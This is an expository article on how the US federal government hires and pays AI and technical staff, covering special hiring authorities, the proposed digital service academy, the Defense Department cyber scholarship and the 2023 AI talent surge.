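# Special Hiring Authorities and a Digital Service Academy for AI Talent in the US Government

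## How the federal government hires and pays technical staff

Special hiring authorities legally permit US federal agencies to fill jobs without some of the steps that civil service law normally requires. A digital service academy would be a new institution, modeled on the military academies, that trains civilians in computing and sends its graduates to work in government. Supporters propose both because they say the government lacks people who can build, buy and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

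*Digital Services* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described a severe shortage of expertise in fields such as AI, data science and cybersecurity. One official at GAO's roundtable worked for an agency with over 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was still telling agencies to set aside positions and money for technology hires, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*.

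People disagree about the remedy. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, proposed a digital service academy in its final report of March 2021. Others want Congress to grant new powers to hire or to pay. Sceptics think agencies already have most of the powers they need and use them poorly. Which remedy is best depends largely on where applicants lose time under the present rules and whether the law causes the delay.

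### One applicant in the competitive service

An experienced machine-learning engineer who wants to work for a federal department would most likely apply for a job in the competitive service, the default part of the civil service, where applicants compete under common rules. About 1.2 million people held such jobs in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), which describes the process step by step.

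Under an October 2025 executive order, a hiring committee in each agency must approve every vacancy. Staff then write or confirm a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the skills they require. After that, the agency posts an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site, with the grade, starting pay, duties and how applicants will be rated. The Merit Hiring Plan, a memorandum that the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for all but the most junior jobs, including one on how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

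When the announcement closes, human resources staff check that the engineer is legally eligible (usually this means a US citizen) and meets the minimum qualifications. They then assess the applicants, a step that used to be weak for technical jobs. *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reported that 90 percent of competitive announcements open to the public relied solely on a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources. An engineer who gave herself top marks could outrank a better one who did not. The Merit Hiring Plan now bars agencies from ranking people on self-ratings without OPM's permission and requires at least one technical or alternative assessment for every competitive hire. Agencies have some way to go, since OPM's baseline for fiscal year 2024 was about 20 percent of positions using competency-based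 assessments.

The way agencies rank applicants has also changed. From 2010, agencies sorted applicants into broad bands such as "best qualified" and treated everyone in a band as equal. OPM's "rule of many" replaces the bands with numerical scores. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring* reported that the rule took effect on November 7, 2025, with full compliance due by March 9, 2026. The agency decides how far down the ranked list a manager may look. OPM (2025) lets it take a set number or a set percentage of the top applicants, or choose a minimum score, which it can justify either by the job analysis or by the needs of the business.

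OPM's *Rule of Many Part 1 Presentation* (2025) states that the new ranking keeps veterans' preference, the legal advantage that eligible veterans have in federal hiring. These veterans receive extra points and go ahead of non-veterans with the same or a lower score. OPM's *Rule of Many FAQs* give the example of an agency that sets a cut-off of 95. Staff score the assessment and add the veterans' points before they rank the candidates, so a veteran who earned 91 and receives five points meets the cut-off with 96, while a non-veteran with 94 does not. According to OPM, a manager who wants to pass over a higher-ranked veteran must request an exception from the agency's human resources official or from OPM.

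The manager receives a certificate listing candidates' names, ratings and preference codes, and decides whom to interview and how many times. If the manager chooses our engineer, she gets an offer, but she cannot start until the agency has checked her suitability by reviewing her character and conduct. If the work involves classified information, she also needs a security clearance before she starts.

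### How long it takes

OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) reports that federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, the latest official figure, against a target of 80. The average has changed little since 2021. It was 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days more than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

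FAS divided the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day at work. Announcing, rating and ranking all fall within the first 55 days, so an authority to skip them does not shorten the other 46.

Security clearances can make the second part of the wait, after the offer is accepted, much longer than average. There is no good official figure for clearance times comparable to OPM's. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), estimates two to six months or more for the average new hire, depending on the clearance level and complications such as foreign business ties. Six months for clearance plus the 55 days before an accepted offer would mean a wait of nearly eight months for our engineer. That is close to the nine-month average for onboarding that one participant reported to GAO in 2021, who also described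 a digital services leader who took 19 months. An agency can shorten the wait with an interim clearance, which lets a person start work before the final decision if the first review raises no concerns. LawAI finds that agencies appear to use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance of a later refusal.

All of these averages are less reliable than they look. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the government lacks complete and reliable hiring data. Even GAO, which audits other agencies, has had trouble measuring its own hiring. *Time to Hire* (2026), by GAO's inspector general, found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its mission-critical jobs, including those in information technology, and that the agency's internal calculations had left out about 30 percent of those hires.

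### Other routes to the same job

A department that wants to hire an engineer sooner has several alternatives to an ordinary competition. They differ most in how they affect the ranked list of applicants.

| Route | Public announcement | Rating and ranking | Veterans' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Required | Required | Applies |
| Direct-hire authority | Required | Dropped | Does not apply |
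| Schedule A | Usually optional | Agency may skip scores | Applies, in weaker form if OPM exempts the job |
| Intergovernmental assignment | None | None | No ranked list to which points could attach |
| Shared certificate | Done once, for several agencies | Done once, for several agencies | Depends on how the first agency built the list |

**Direct-hire authority** lets agencies hire without rating, ranking or veterans' preference, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. OPM can grant it to one agency or across the government when candidates are severely scarce or the need is critical. Managers should select qualified veterans as they find them, just as they would any other qualified candidate. The agency must still post the job on USAJOBS, follow the rules that protect displaced federal employees, and confirm that the candidate meets the qualification and suitability requirements. New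 hires serve the usual one-year probation.

A direct-hire authority for AI jobs has existed since December 29, 2023. It covers information technology specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts from grade GS-9 to GS-15, and it runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it earlier. The department therefore needs no new law to hire our engineer without a ranked list. Every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications goes to the hiring manager, as the Department of the Interior's *Using Direct Hiring Authorities* (2021) explains. With no scores to rely on, the manager has to be able to tell a strong machine-learning engineer from a weak one. Direct hire is also common. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that protects the merit principles in federal employment, found in *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021) that direct-hire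 appointments of all types made up almost 30 percent of competitive-service hires in fiscal year 2018.

**Schedule A** is one category of the excepted service, the federal jobs exempt from standard competitive procedures. OPM decides which positions belong in it. The Tech Force, a program that OPM announced in December 2025 to bring in technologists for one or two years, uses this route. The agency can send an engineer's name to the manager after checking only that she is eligible, without scoring her, so the process can move very fast.

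Veterans' preference applies to Schedule A hiring, though not to direct hire. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment in the Excepted Service* (2025), an agency that scores Schedule A applicants adds five or ten points for eligible veterans, and one that refers applicants without scores must mark veterans' preference beside their names. OPM may agree in writing to exempt particular Schedule A positions from these procedures, but the agency must still follow the principle of preference "as far as administratively feasible" and tell a qualified veteran who asks why they were not selected. FEDweek's *OPM Finalizes Excepted Service Hiring Changes* likewise says that preference applies unless OPM specifically excludes the position.

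An engineer hired under Schedule A normally gains no competitive status, so if she later wants a permanent job in the competitive service, she has to compete for it as an outside applicant would. The exception is non-competitive eligibility, which lets a person move into such a job without competing against the public. The president can grant this status by executive order, and Peace Corps alumni already have it.

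The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and state and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centers and other eligible organizations, according to GAO. If an engineer teaches at a university, an agency can negotiate with the university to bring her in without a job announcement or competition. The agency can either appoint her temporarily, outside the competitive-service appointment rules, or take her on detail while she remains a university employee. She still needs a clearance for classified work. Agencies cannot use the Act to bring in engineers from commercial AI companies. One official told GAO that the Act helps where OPM has no job category for a digital specialty.

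**A shared certificate** is a list of candidates whom one agency or OPM has assessed and several agencies may hire. It is more a way to reuse work than a separate legal power. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* describes a pooled version, in which OPM assesses the applicants and creates a roster from which agencies choose. A second agency can skip the announcement, waiting period and assessment, but it still has to handle the interview, offer, checks and clearance. The rules on veterans presumably come from the procedure that produced the list, so a list from an ordinary competition would already include veterans' points. OPM is aiming for an average of three selections per job announcement in fiscal year 2026 and plans more pooling in 2027.

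### Pay

Most of these hiring routes change how engineers enter government but not how much they are paid. White-collar federal jobs mostly fall under the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. A job's duties determine its grade. Employees move up the steps based on experience, performance and time served, and they also receive a supplement based on local labor costs. The market salary for a machine-learning engineer does not directly affect GS pay.

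The law also caps General Schedule pay, including the local supplement, at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That level is $197,200 in 2026. In expensive cities, pay reaches the cap before the top of the scale, so employees on several of the higher GS-15 steps all earn the same amount. According to Federal News Network, OPM director Scott Kupor told reporters that most Tech Force recruits would start at GS-13 or GS-14, earning roughly $130,000 to $195,000. A recruit at the top of that range could receive only about $2,000 more before reaching the cap.

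Agencies have a little room to improve an offer. They can start a well-qualified recruit above the bottom step of a grade, repay student loans, or offer a recruitment incentive, and OPM approves special salary rates for some occupations. FAS reported that in fiscal year 2024 a quarter of hiring managers did not know about the incentives available to them. Some agencies have separate pay systems with higher ceilings. A university employee on detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can keep her university salary.

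### Three jobs under one name

"AI talent" can mean quite different people, and an agency may be short of one sort while it has enough of another.

Most of the demand seems to be for people who modernize the government's own software by replacing old systems, turning paper records into usable data and building AI tools into public services. LawAI judges that the Tech Force leans heavily toward this work. Agencies also need to retain the people they hire. One participant in GAO's roundtable described an agency that recruited AI staff through the ordinary civil service process before it had the technology or projects ready for them. Most of them left because they lacked relevant work.

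Other staff buy AI systems. Contract specialists negotiate, administer and close out the contracts, and they need a colleague who can tell whether the product does what the vendor promises. The AI direct-hire authority does not list contract specialists, but a separate one for scientific and technical occupations covers them at GS-11 to GS-15. An agency that relies more on outside firms has a greater need for good buyers because, as one official told GAO, contractors keep strictly to the tasks in the contract. Participants also thought that agencies should keep data security, privacy and risk management in-house.

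The smallest and most specialized group evaluates frontier models, the most capable AI systems that companies are developing. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test what these models can do and what risks they carry. Evaluators must understand the models well enough to design tests that the developers' own engineers would take seriously, so the government competes directly with those developers for the same few people. Some of the work also bears on national security. For these recruits, the pay cap and the clearance queue, which direct-hire authority does not remove, are likely to matter more than the ranked list.

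## The academy proposal of 2020–2022 and the scholarships Congress chose instead

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, a summary of the workforce chapter in its 2021 final report, argues that the biggest obstacle to recruiting technologists is their belief, too often correct, that government offers little meaningful work and few modern tools. It treats higher private salaries, cumbersome federal hiring and slow clearances as real but lesser obstacles.

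The evidence for this ranking is thin. The commission cites discussions its staff held in May 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service, two Pentagon technology bodies. Insiders can describe what frustrates people who took government jobs, but they can say little about engineers who never applied.

The commission also argued that the government could not end the shortage by recruiting, because the country had too few people to recruit. In 2020 the United States had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs, while its universities produced 71,000 new computer scientists a year. The comparison is rough because it sets all the jobs open at one time against one year's graduates.

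These two claims call for different remedies. The government should train more people if people are scarce, but if meaningful work is scarce, new graduates will be as frustrated as their colleagues until agencies provide better tools, data and career paths. NSCAI recommended both remedies. It wanted new civilian job categories for software, data science and AI, and a "Digital Corps" inside each large department to manage specialists' careers, much as the Army's Medical Corps does for doctors. The academy was its main proposal for addressing the shortage of people.

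### Why a university and not more scholarships

The government already paid for students' degrees in return for service. The National Science Foundation's CyberCorps program covers cybersecurity, and the Defense Department's SMART program covers science and engineering more broadly. In its July 2020 recommendations to Congress, NSCAI (2020) called both somewhat successful but gave two reasons they would not be enough.

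One was the number of graduates. CyberCorps produced an average of 275 a year between 2015 and 2019, and SMART about 315 a year between 2016 and 2019, with roughly half of SMART's 2019 awards going to digital fields. The academy would have started with a class of 500, so it might have doubled the supply. But Congress could have achieved the same increase by funding more scholarships, which cost about $70,000 per student per year. The commission asked for 185 more at $13 million. The $40 million it requested for the academy's first two years covered only administration, with the site and buildings extra, and would have paid for about 570 student-years of scholarship.

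The other reason was culture, which more scholarships would not have helped. Scholarship students enter government from dozens of universities, without shared training or a shared aim of modernizing government. The military academies supply only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers, but their graduates hold a disproportionate share of senior posts and shape the services' standards. José-Marie Griffiths, a commissioner and university president, told reporters that the commission had considered a network of existing universities. According to Federal News Network, the commissioners dropped the idea because it would have overlapped with CyberCorps and because they thought a leadership culture needed a single institution.

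It is hard to say whether 500 graduates a year could have had that effect on the whole federal government. With five classes serving their obligation at once, the academy would have supplied about 2,500 people, not many more than the 2,000-odd digital vacancies that one official reported to GAO at a single agency. The cultural argument also depends on graduates staying long after their obligation ends and rising to senior posts, and it would have taken decades to learn whether they did.

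### The academy on paper

The academy would have been an accredited university and an independent federal entity, funded by the government and private donors. An interagency board would have advised it, with help from a committee of technology leaders from business and universities. Students would have paid nothing for tuition, room or board. They could have majored in AI, cybersecurity, robotics or computational biology, among other subjects, and combined their major with a field such as economics or philosophy.

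NSCAI planned the four years in some detail:

- **First year:** a core curriculum that included American government and law as well as mathematics and computer science, then a summer internship at a private company.
- **Second year:** a choice of major and an application for a security clearance, followed by internships at two government agencies.
- **Third year:** the first day of class would bind the student to five years of government service after graduation, the same trigger that the military academies use. Another private-sector internship would follow.
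- **Fourth year:** each student would rank the agencies and career fields they preferred, and the academy would match those lists to the government's needs. The interagency board would set a minimum and maximum number of graduates for each agency every year.

This plan handled the wait for security clearances well. It aimed for every student to graduate with at least a secret clearance, so most of the wait would have passed while they were still studying.

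The academy would have done less about pay. Graduates would have started at GS-7 and could have reached GS-11 by the end of their five years. Two participants in GAO's 2021 roundtable said that GS-9 was then the lowest level at which the government paid digital staff, which would have put new academy graduates two grades below their lowest-graded colleagues. They would also have had the skills of a new bachelor's graduate. They might in time have become good builders and buyers of software, but few could have tested frontier models soon after arriving.

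In *Making a U.S. Digital Service Academy Work*, Schramm and Lyons (2020) called the academy an excellent idea but thought its success would depend on recruiting and keeping teachers who still practiced in the field. They proposed four-year terms for the first instructors, timed to match a class of students, and warned against an "ivory tower" with permanent staff who judged themselves by their own measures. The commission's plan, by contrast, called for tenure-track professors alongside adjuncts from technology companies. Schramm and Lyons also wanted Congress to create different pay scales and make it easy for people to move between government and industry, but such movement is hard to combine with a corps of career leaders.

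### When the first graduates would have started work

The 2020 plan allowed two years to find a site, hire faculty and begin accreditation. The first class would have started at the beginning of the third year and graduated in the sixth or seventh. By March 2021 the schedule was longer, and Federal News Network reported that the first students would enroll three to five years after Congress authorized the academy.

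Even if Congress had approved the academy in the defense act of December 2021, the first after the final report, it would have no graduates in government yet. They would have started work in 2027 or 2028 on the 2020 schedule, or between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030 on the later one.

Robert Work, the commission's vice-chairman and a former deputy secretary of defense, was much more optimistic. He said the academy would take "maybe a year to stand up" and would help the government become AI-ready by 2025, the commission's target date. The commission's own timetable rules that out, because the first class would have been in its second year at best in 2025.

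### The draft bill

The academy's legislative text came from the commission. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that NSCAI sent Congress a specific proposal with its July 2020 recommendations, and that neither chamber put the academy in its defense bill that summer. The final report included suggested legislative language in an appendix, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). No member of Congress appears to have introduced a Digital Service Academy Act.

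Federal Budget IQ put the commission's requests at more than $170 billion over several years and advised readers to treat them as aspirational. The academy accounted for only $40 million of that, although a campus would have cost far more. A similar proposal had come before Congress in 2007–2008, when a Senate bill would have created a Public Service Academy within the Department of Homeland Security as the country's first national civilian university, but no such university exists.

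### A part-time reserve

NSCAI also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for experienced technologists who would help the government but would not leave their jobs. Neither an academy nor a faster hiring process could attract these people. Members would have worked at least 38 days a year, roughly the commitment of a military reservist. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have chosen full-time leaders for small teams, and each leader would have recruited reservists and picked projects.

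In the commission's hypothetical example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needs a database improved and its staff trained. A team leader sends four reservists for 14 days to work on the database and two for ten days to teach, and the CDC pays for their time. Reservists would have kept their civilian jobs under the legal protections that cover military reservists, and each could have received up to $50,000 for training or student loans. The commission asked for $16 million over two years to start the corps but acknowledged that part-time staff could not replace full-time employees.

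Unlike the academy, the reserve became a bill, which Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in July 2021. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021) would have put the corps in the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, instead of OMB. Reservists would have signed up for three years and worked at least 30 days each year. The bill would have authorized $30 million.

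Its pay terms were poor. Reservists could earn no more than $10,000 a year, which for 30 days' work comes to $333 a day, or about $87,000 over a full working year. That is well below what a senior engineer could earn even on the General Schedule. Unless the agency excused them, reservists who refused an assignment would have owed a fine equal to the pay they had not yet earned plus the cost of their training, so one who quit early would have owed more than one who quit late. These terms might have suited people who wanted to serve and did not need the money, but they gave everyone else a reason not to join.

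The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021), and went to the House oversight committee. Gonzales and Kelly tried again in January 2023 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023). Gonzales introduced another version that June, with 10 cosponsors. ProPublica's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) lists no action after its referral to two committees.

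### What agencies said they could absorb

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wanted an academy, asked GAO to find out what federal technology leaders thought of the idea. GAO held a half-day virtual roundtable on October 13, 2021. Twelve of the 15 participants were federal officials, from agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Trade Commission. The others came from New York University and two nonprofits, the Data Foundation and the Partnership for Public Service. No participant came from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, whose talent shortage had alarmed NSCAI most.

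The participants thought an academy could help, but that a master's program might suit agencies better than an undergraduate one because agencies needed people who could lead projects and curate data. One option was a combined degree lasting four to five years. Nobody could say how large the academy should be, and participants said agencies would first have to estimate each year how many graduates they could take.

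Staffing limits might have kept that number low. OMB manages the size of agencies by allocating full-time positions, and an agency at its limit cannot add staff even when it has the money. It has to use contractors instead, and participants said that having so many contractors leaves fewer agency staff to mentor new hires. The academy's graduates would have faced the same limits unless Congress or OMB also gave agencies more positions.

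The roundtable also gave some support to NSCAI's diagnosis. The agency that lost most of its AI recruits because it had no projects ready for them had been able to hire people but failed to use them. But the same participant said that staff on fixed terms had left for better-paid jobs in industry when their terms ended, so pay mattered too. Both accounts come from one official at one agency. GAO chose participants for their knowledge and collected their opinions. It did not measure how many technologists agencies had lost, or why, so its report cannot establish whether work or pay matters more.

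### The case for contractors

An agency that cannot add staff, or cannot match private salaries, can hire a company to do the work. NSCAI set out to answer one version of the case for contracting, which held that the government should manage projects and handle data itself but "outsource all development." Contractors can pay engineers market salaries, and the agency avoids a long hiring process for each engineer. It can also end the contract when the project is over.

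NSCAI disagreed, arguing that an agency that relies solely on contractors for digital expertise eventually understands the technology too poorly to make good purchases without their advice. The firm selling a system then has a large say in judging whether the government needs it and whether it works. The commission considered this a national security risk.

The commission's reply is persuasive against outsourcing everything, which is the position the commission chose to attack. It is less persuasive against an agency that contracts out most of its programming but keeps a few experts to write requirements and test what vendors deliver. Those experts need enough experience to argue with a vendor's engineers, and a new graduate at GS-7 would take years to gain it. The reply is therefore a good argument for employing technical staff in government, but a weaker one for building a university.

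### How the academy became a scholarship

Gillibrand's plan closely followed NSCAI's. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *NDAA Final Language Includes Roadmap To Establish Gillibrand's Seminal Cyber Academy* (2021) described an academy that would graduate several hundred students a year. Students would earn a free undergraduate degree, complete internships, apply early for a security clearance and serve for a period as civilians anywhere in the federal government. It also noted that only 6 percent of federal employees in computing jobs were under 30.

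She obtained only a study in the defense act of December 2021. The Defense Department had until January 1, 2023, to assess whether to establish a National Cyber Academy. On December 23, 2022, nine days before that deadline, the next annual defense act became law and created a scholarship program instead.

The law called the program the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, although it had no campus, faculty or degree of its own. Nextgov's *Gillibrand subs military-services style cyber academy idea for DOD scholarship program* quoted a Gillibrand spokesperson calling the scholarship "more a bridge" to an academy. The senator still wanted a physical institution but expected it to take years, and the scholarship would make progress in the meantime. A GAO official warned that the new program would have to work with CyberCorps, not compete with it. Overlap with CyberCorps had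 already led NSCAI to reject a network of existing universities.

The program pays for tuition, fees, books, room and board for up to five years at existing institutions. It covers AI and machine learning, among other subjects, according to AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy")* (2022). The statute requires service "equal to the length of the scholarship," so a student with two years of funding must work for two years. Press accounts differed on the length of service. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Cyber and Digital Service Academy Is Expanding the Cyber Workforce* (2023) gave a flat five years, the term in NSCAI's academy plan.

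Recipients who leave before completing one year of service must repay everything, with interest from the date of the award. After that, the amount owed falls in proportion to the time served. Someone who received a four-year scholarship and left after two years of service would owe half.

Congress amended the program in December 2023 and shortened its name to the Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Scholarship Program* now also allows graduates to work for intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department, but limits them to 10 percent of a graduating class unless the department certifies that it cannot place the rest itself. The program does not supply graduates to civilian departments such as Agriculture or Health and Human Services. The academies proposed by NSCAI and Gillibrand would both have served the whole government, and the officials at GAO's roundtable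 came from agencies that the scholarship does not supply.

### Awards and jobs

From fiscal year 2026, the Defense Department must award at least 1,000 scholarships a year. That is twice the size of NSCAI's proposed first class, but many of the awards may last only a year or two. The Secretary of Defense can also go below 1,000 by notifying Congress that the department needs fewer.

In July 2025 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced that the defense bill then before Congress included money to roughly double the number of scholarships (*Gillibrand Announces FY2026 Defense Bill Wins*, 2025). The bill also encouraged the department to admit freshmen and sophomores, which suggests the program had mostly funded students near the end of their degrees. If so, most recipients owed far less than five years of service.

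The number of awards matters less than how many recipients take government jobs and stay in them. The law requires the department to evaluate and publish placement rates, job titles, how long graduates wait for a job and how long they stay in it. These figures would be the fairest basis for comparing the scholarship with an academy, since a shared culture should lead people to stay longer.

CyberCorps has a much longer history. NSCAI reported in 2020 that CyberCorps placed 92 to 95 percent of its graduates. By December 2022 the program had placed more than 4,500 people in government organizations, including state and local ones, according to Nextgov. Agencies were hiring in those years, but scholars who graduated into the federal hiring freeze of 2025 had trouble finding the government jobs their scholarships required, and the difficulty continued into 2026.

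Students carry much of this risk. Under the Defense Department's program, a recipient who does not fulfill the service obligation must repay the money, and the U.S. Code makes no explicit exception for a graduate who applied for jobs and found none. Some relief is possible, since the Code also requires the department to prioritize placing scholars and to count those it releases from their obligations. An academy would have faced the same problem with a whole class at once, because its plan to match every graduate to an agency assumed agencies would have open positions.

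## Existing authorities and the case for pay reform, 2023–2025

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, was meant to bring trained people into government within months, rather than the years that scholarships take. It relied on hiring powers that agencies already had or that OPM could grant without Congress. The White House called this effort the National AI Talent Surge. It is the closest thing to a test of whether the government can hire the AI talent it needs without new legislation.

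### What the surge added

In December 2023 OPM granted two authorities in one memo, *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The first was the direct-hire authority for computing and analyst jobs in AI. The second allowed temporary Schedule A appointments for staff who would carry out the order. These appointments could last up to four years, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's April 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. In 2024 OPM also extended older direct-hire authorities for scientific, acquisition and cybersecurity jobs, as the Department of the Interior's *Extension and Amendment of Government-wide Direct Hire Appointing Authorities* (2024) records.

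Three existing programs also recruited for the surge. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program places senior technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The U.S. Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and then moves them into permanent federal jobs. The U.S. Digital Service, founded in 2014 after the troubled launch of the government's health insurance website, repairs public-facing systems. Sitaraman and Eyre, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, explain that the Digital Service hires under Schedule A for two years, with one possible two-year extension.

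The two fellowship programs drew more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. The Digital Service attracted 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant AI expertise, and hired 23 technologists.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an AI Corps in February 2024 and planned to hire 50 people for it through direct hire. The department's chief information officer, Hysen (2024), reported over 6,000 applications in *Finding 500,000*, his testimony to a House committee. By late June, seven people had started work and 19 were going through onboarding. Even with direct hire, the department had to choose among the applicants and vet them.

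### Who counted as an AI hire

By March 31, 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling" roles, and the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Service had added 22. In July, the White House (2024) counted over 200 hires, including fellows and members of the AI Corps. In November, OPM (2024) reported that the surge had brought in over 250 "AI practitioners" in a year.

Many of these people were probably not AI specialists. The official category covers anyone whose main duties are important for successful and responsible AI outcomes, including product managers, economists, civil rights lawyers, technical recruiters and the engineers who build models. The task force separated specialists from other hires only for the two fellowship programs, not for the 150 agency hires. The programs expected to take on 114 people in 2024, with 35 in AI-specific roles, 51 in AI-enabling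 roles and, by subtraction, 28 in neither. If the agencies hired for AI-specific and AI-enabling roles in the same ratio, about 60 of their recruits were specialists, but there is no evidence that they did.

The task force had presented the goal of 500 AI experts as additional to the people already in place, a distinction missing from press coverage. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described the administration as nearly halfway to the goal. Agencies told the task force that they needed another 350 to meet current needs. They also used a very loose definition when reporting their own numbers. The 500 excludes the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 9,000 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal year 2025.

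### Unused powers

The surge gave opponents of new legislation considerable evidence. Thousands of people applied once the government asked, yet only about 30 percent of the announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs used direct hire. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which examined federal job listings since 2016, found expedited hiring in nearly 33 percent of AI-specific listings and 17 percent of other technical ones. The Executive Office of the President's April 2024 report described assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as excellent but underused. In December 2025, an OPM official, Hinton (2025), reminded agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* that they can offer most pay incentives without OPM approval.

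The 30 percent figure somewhat overstates how much agencies neglected these authorities. The surge would have counted a civil rights lawyer, for instance, but the AI direct-hire authority does not cover one. Several agencies also told OPM in its 2024 reviews that they were using direct hire, exchange appointments and fellowships to recruit for AI.

Sitaraman and Eyre argued in 2023 that the government already employed people who understood machine learning, in offices such as the Digital Service and 18F, a technology consultancy inside the General Services Administration. They thought these offices were too small and poorly coordinated. One of their remedies, a U.S. Artificial Intelligence Service to advise agencies, would have needed only an executive order. They also wanted Congress to create a technology administration with more money to coordinate the rest.

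A hiring authority does little good if nobody in the agency has the time or skill to use it. A direct-hire announcement can bring in hundreds of unranked applications, and a human resources office that fills every kind of job may have no one who can judge a machine-learning engineer's work. The Biden administration seems to have accepted this, since it asked Congress for $5 million for a technical recruiting team at OPM and planned a four-month training pilot for staff who handle technical hiring.

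Staff may also have reasons to avoid an unfamiliar hiring method. In August 2026, OPM observed that a human resources employee who innovates risks accusations while others in the agency get the benefits, so many people "freeze." OPM was writing about AI tools in hiring, but the same incentive would discourage someone from trying a new hiring authority. OPM put the average time to hire at 87 days, down from 101 in fiscal year 2024.

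The Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, which let cybersecurity staff work temporarily at other agencies, also shows how little legal authority can achieve by itself. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), 634 employees applied over the life of the program and eight completed a rotation. Some applicants were ineligible, and OPM effectively halted the program when its priorities changed.

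The sceptics are probably right that agencies already had most of the necessary hiring powers, but telling agencies to use them could not be enough. Agencies also had to pay for recruiters and for the tools that new hires need. In the task force's small survey of 161 federal employees, about half had no access to the data, software or computing resources needed to build, test or audit AI. This fits NSCAI's view that poor working conditions deter technologists.

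### What the engineer could earn

Even a good recruiter has to make an offer the engineer will accept. The task force conceded that the government cannot match private pay for technical roles, but it did not say how large the gap was.

At GS-15, our engineer would earn between $147,945 and the $197,200 cap in 2026, depending on her step and location. That is the range in DHS OIG's *Supervisory Auditor (Performance) Job*, a vacancy notice from May. A special salary rate could raise her pay at a lower grade, but the U.S. Code sets the same cap for special rates. Critical pay, for positions that demand extremely high expertise, can ordinarily reach a cabinet secretary's salary of about $253,000, some $56,000 above the General Schedule cap. Like special rates, it requires OPM's approval. DHS has a separate cybersecurity pay system with a similar ceiling. Its 2021 regulation set the normal maximum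 at the vice president's official salary, then $255,800.

OPM sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special rates for cyber, information technology and scientific jobs, on critical pay, and on student loan repayments. The Executive Office of the President summarized the proposal in April 2024. It would also have let OPM authorize agencies to pay larger retention incentives without its case-by-case approval, and created new payments for critical skills and on-call work.

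The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) objects that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and proposes ways to call up outside experts in a crisis. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the salaries. Paying 300 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $60 million a year, a lot for one office but not obviously too much for the whole government. Matching the largest pay packages at AI companies would cost far more.

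A greater worry is that agencies would spend the money badly. From 2020 to 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, paid more than $138 million in incentives to keep cybersecurity staff. An audit by the department's inspector general, reported by The Record, found that CISA had not properly targeted the payments and that its human resources office had kept no records of who received them. The auditors also questioned $1.4 million in back pay to 348 employees. Without records of who received the incentives, CISA cannot show that they helped keep staff, though the audit does not prove that higher pay fails to do so.

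### A separate pay system at Homeland Security

DHS's Cybersecurity Talent Management System lets the department consider market rates when setting pay and build a pool of assessed candidates before a job becomes vacant. Congress approved the system around 2014, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*, but the department did not launch it until November 2021.

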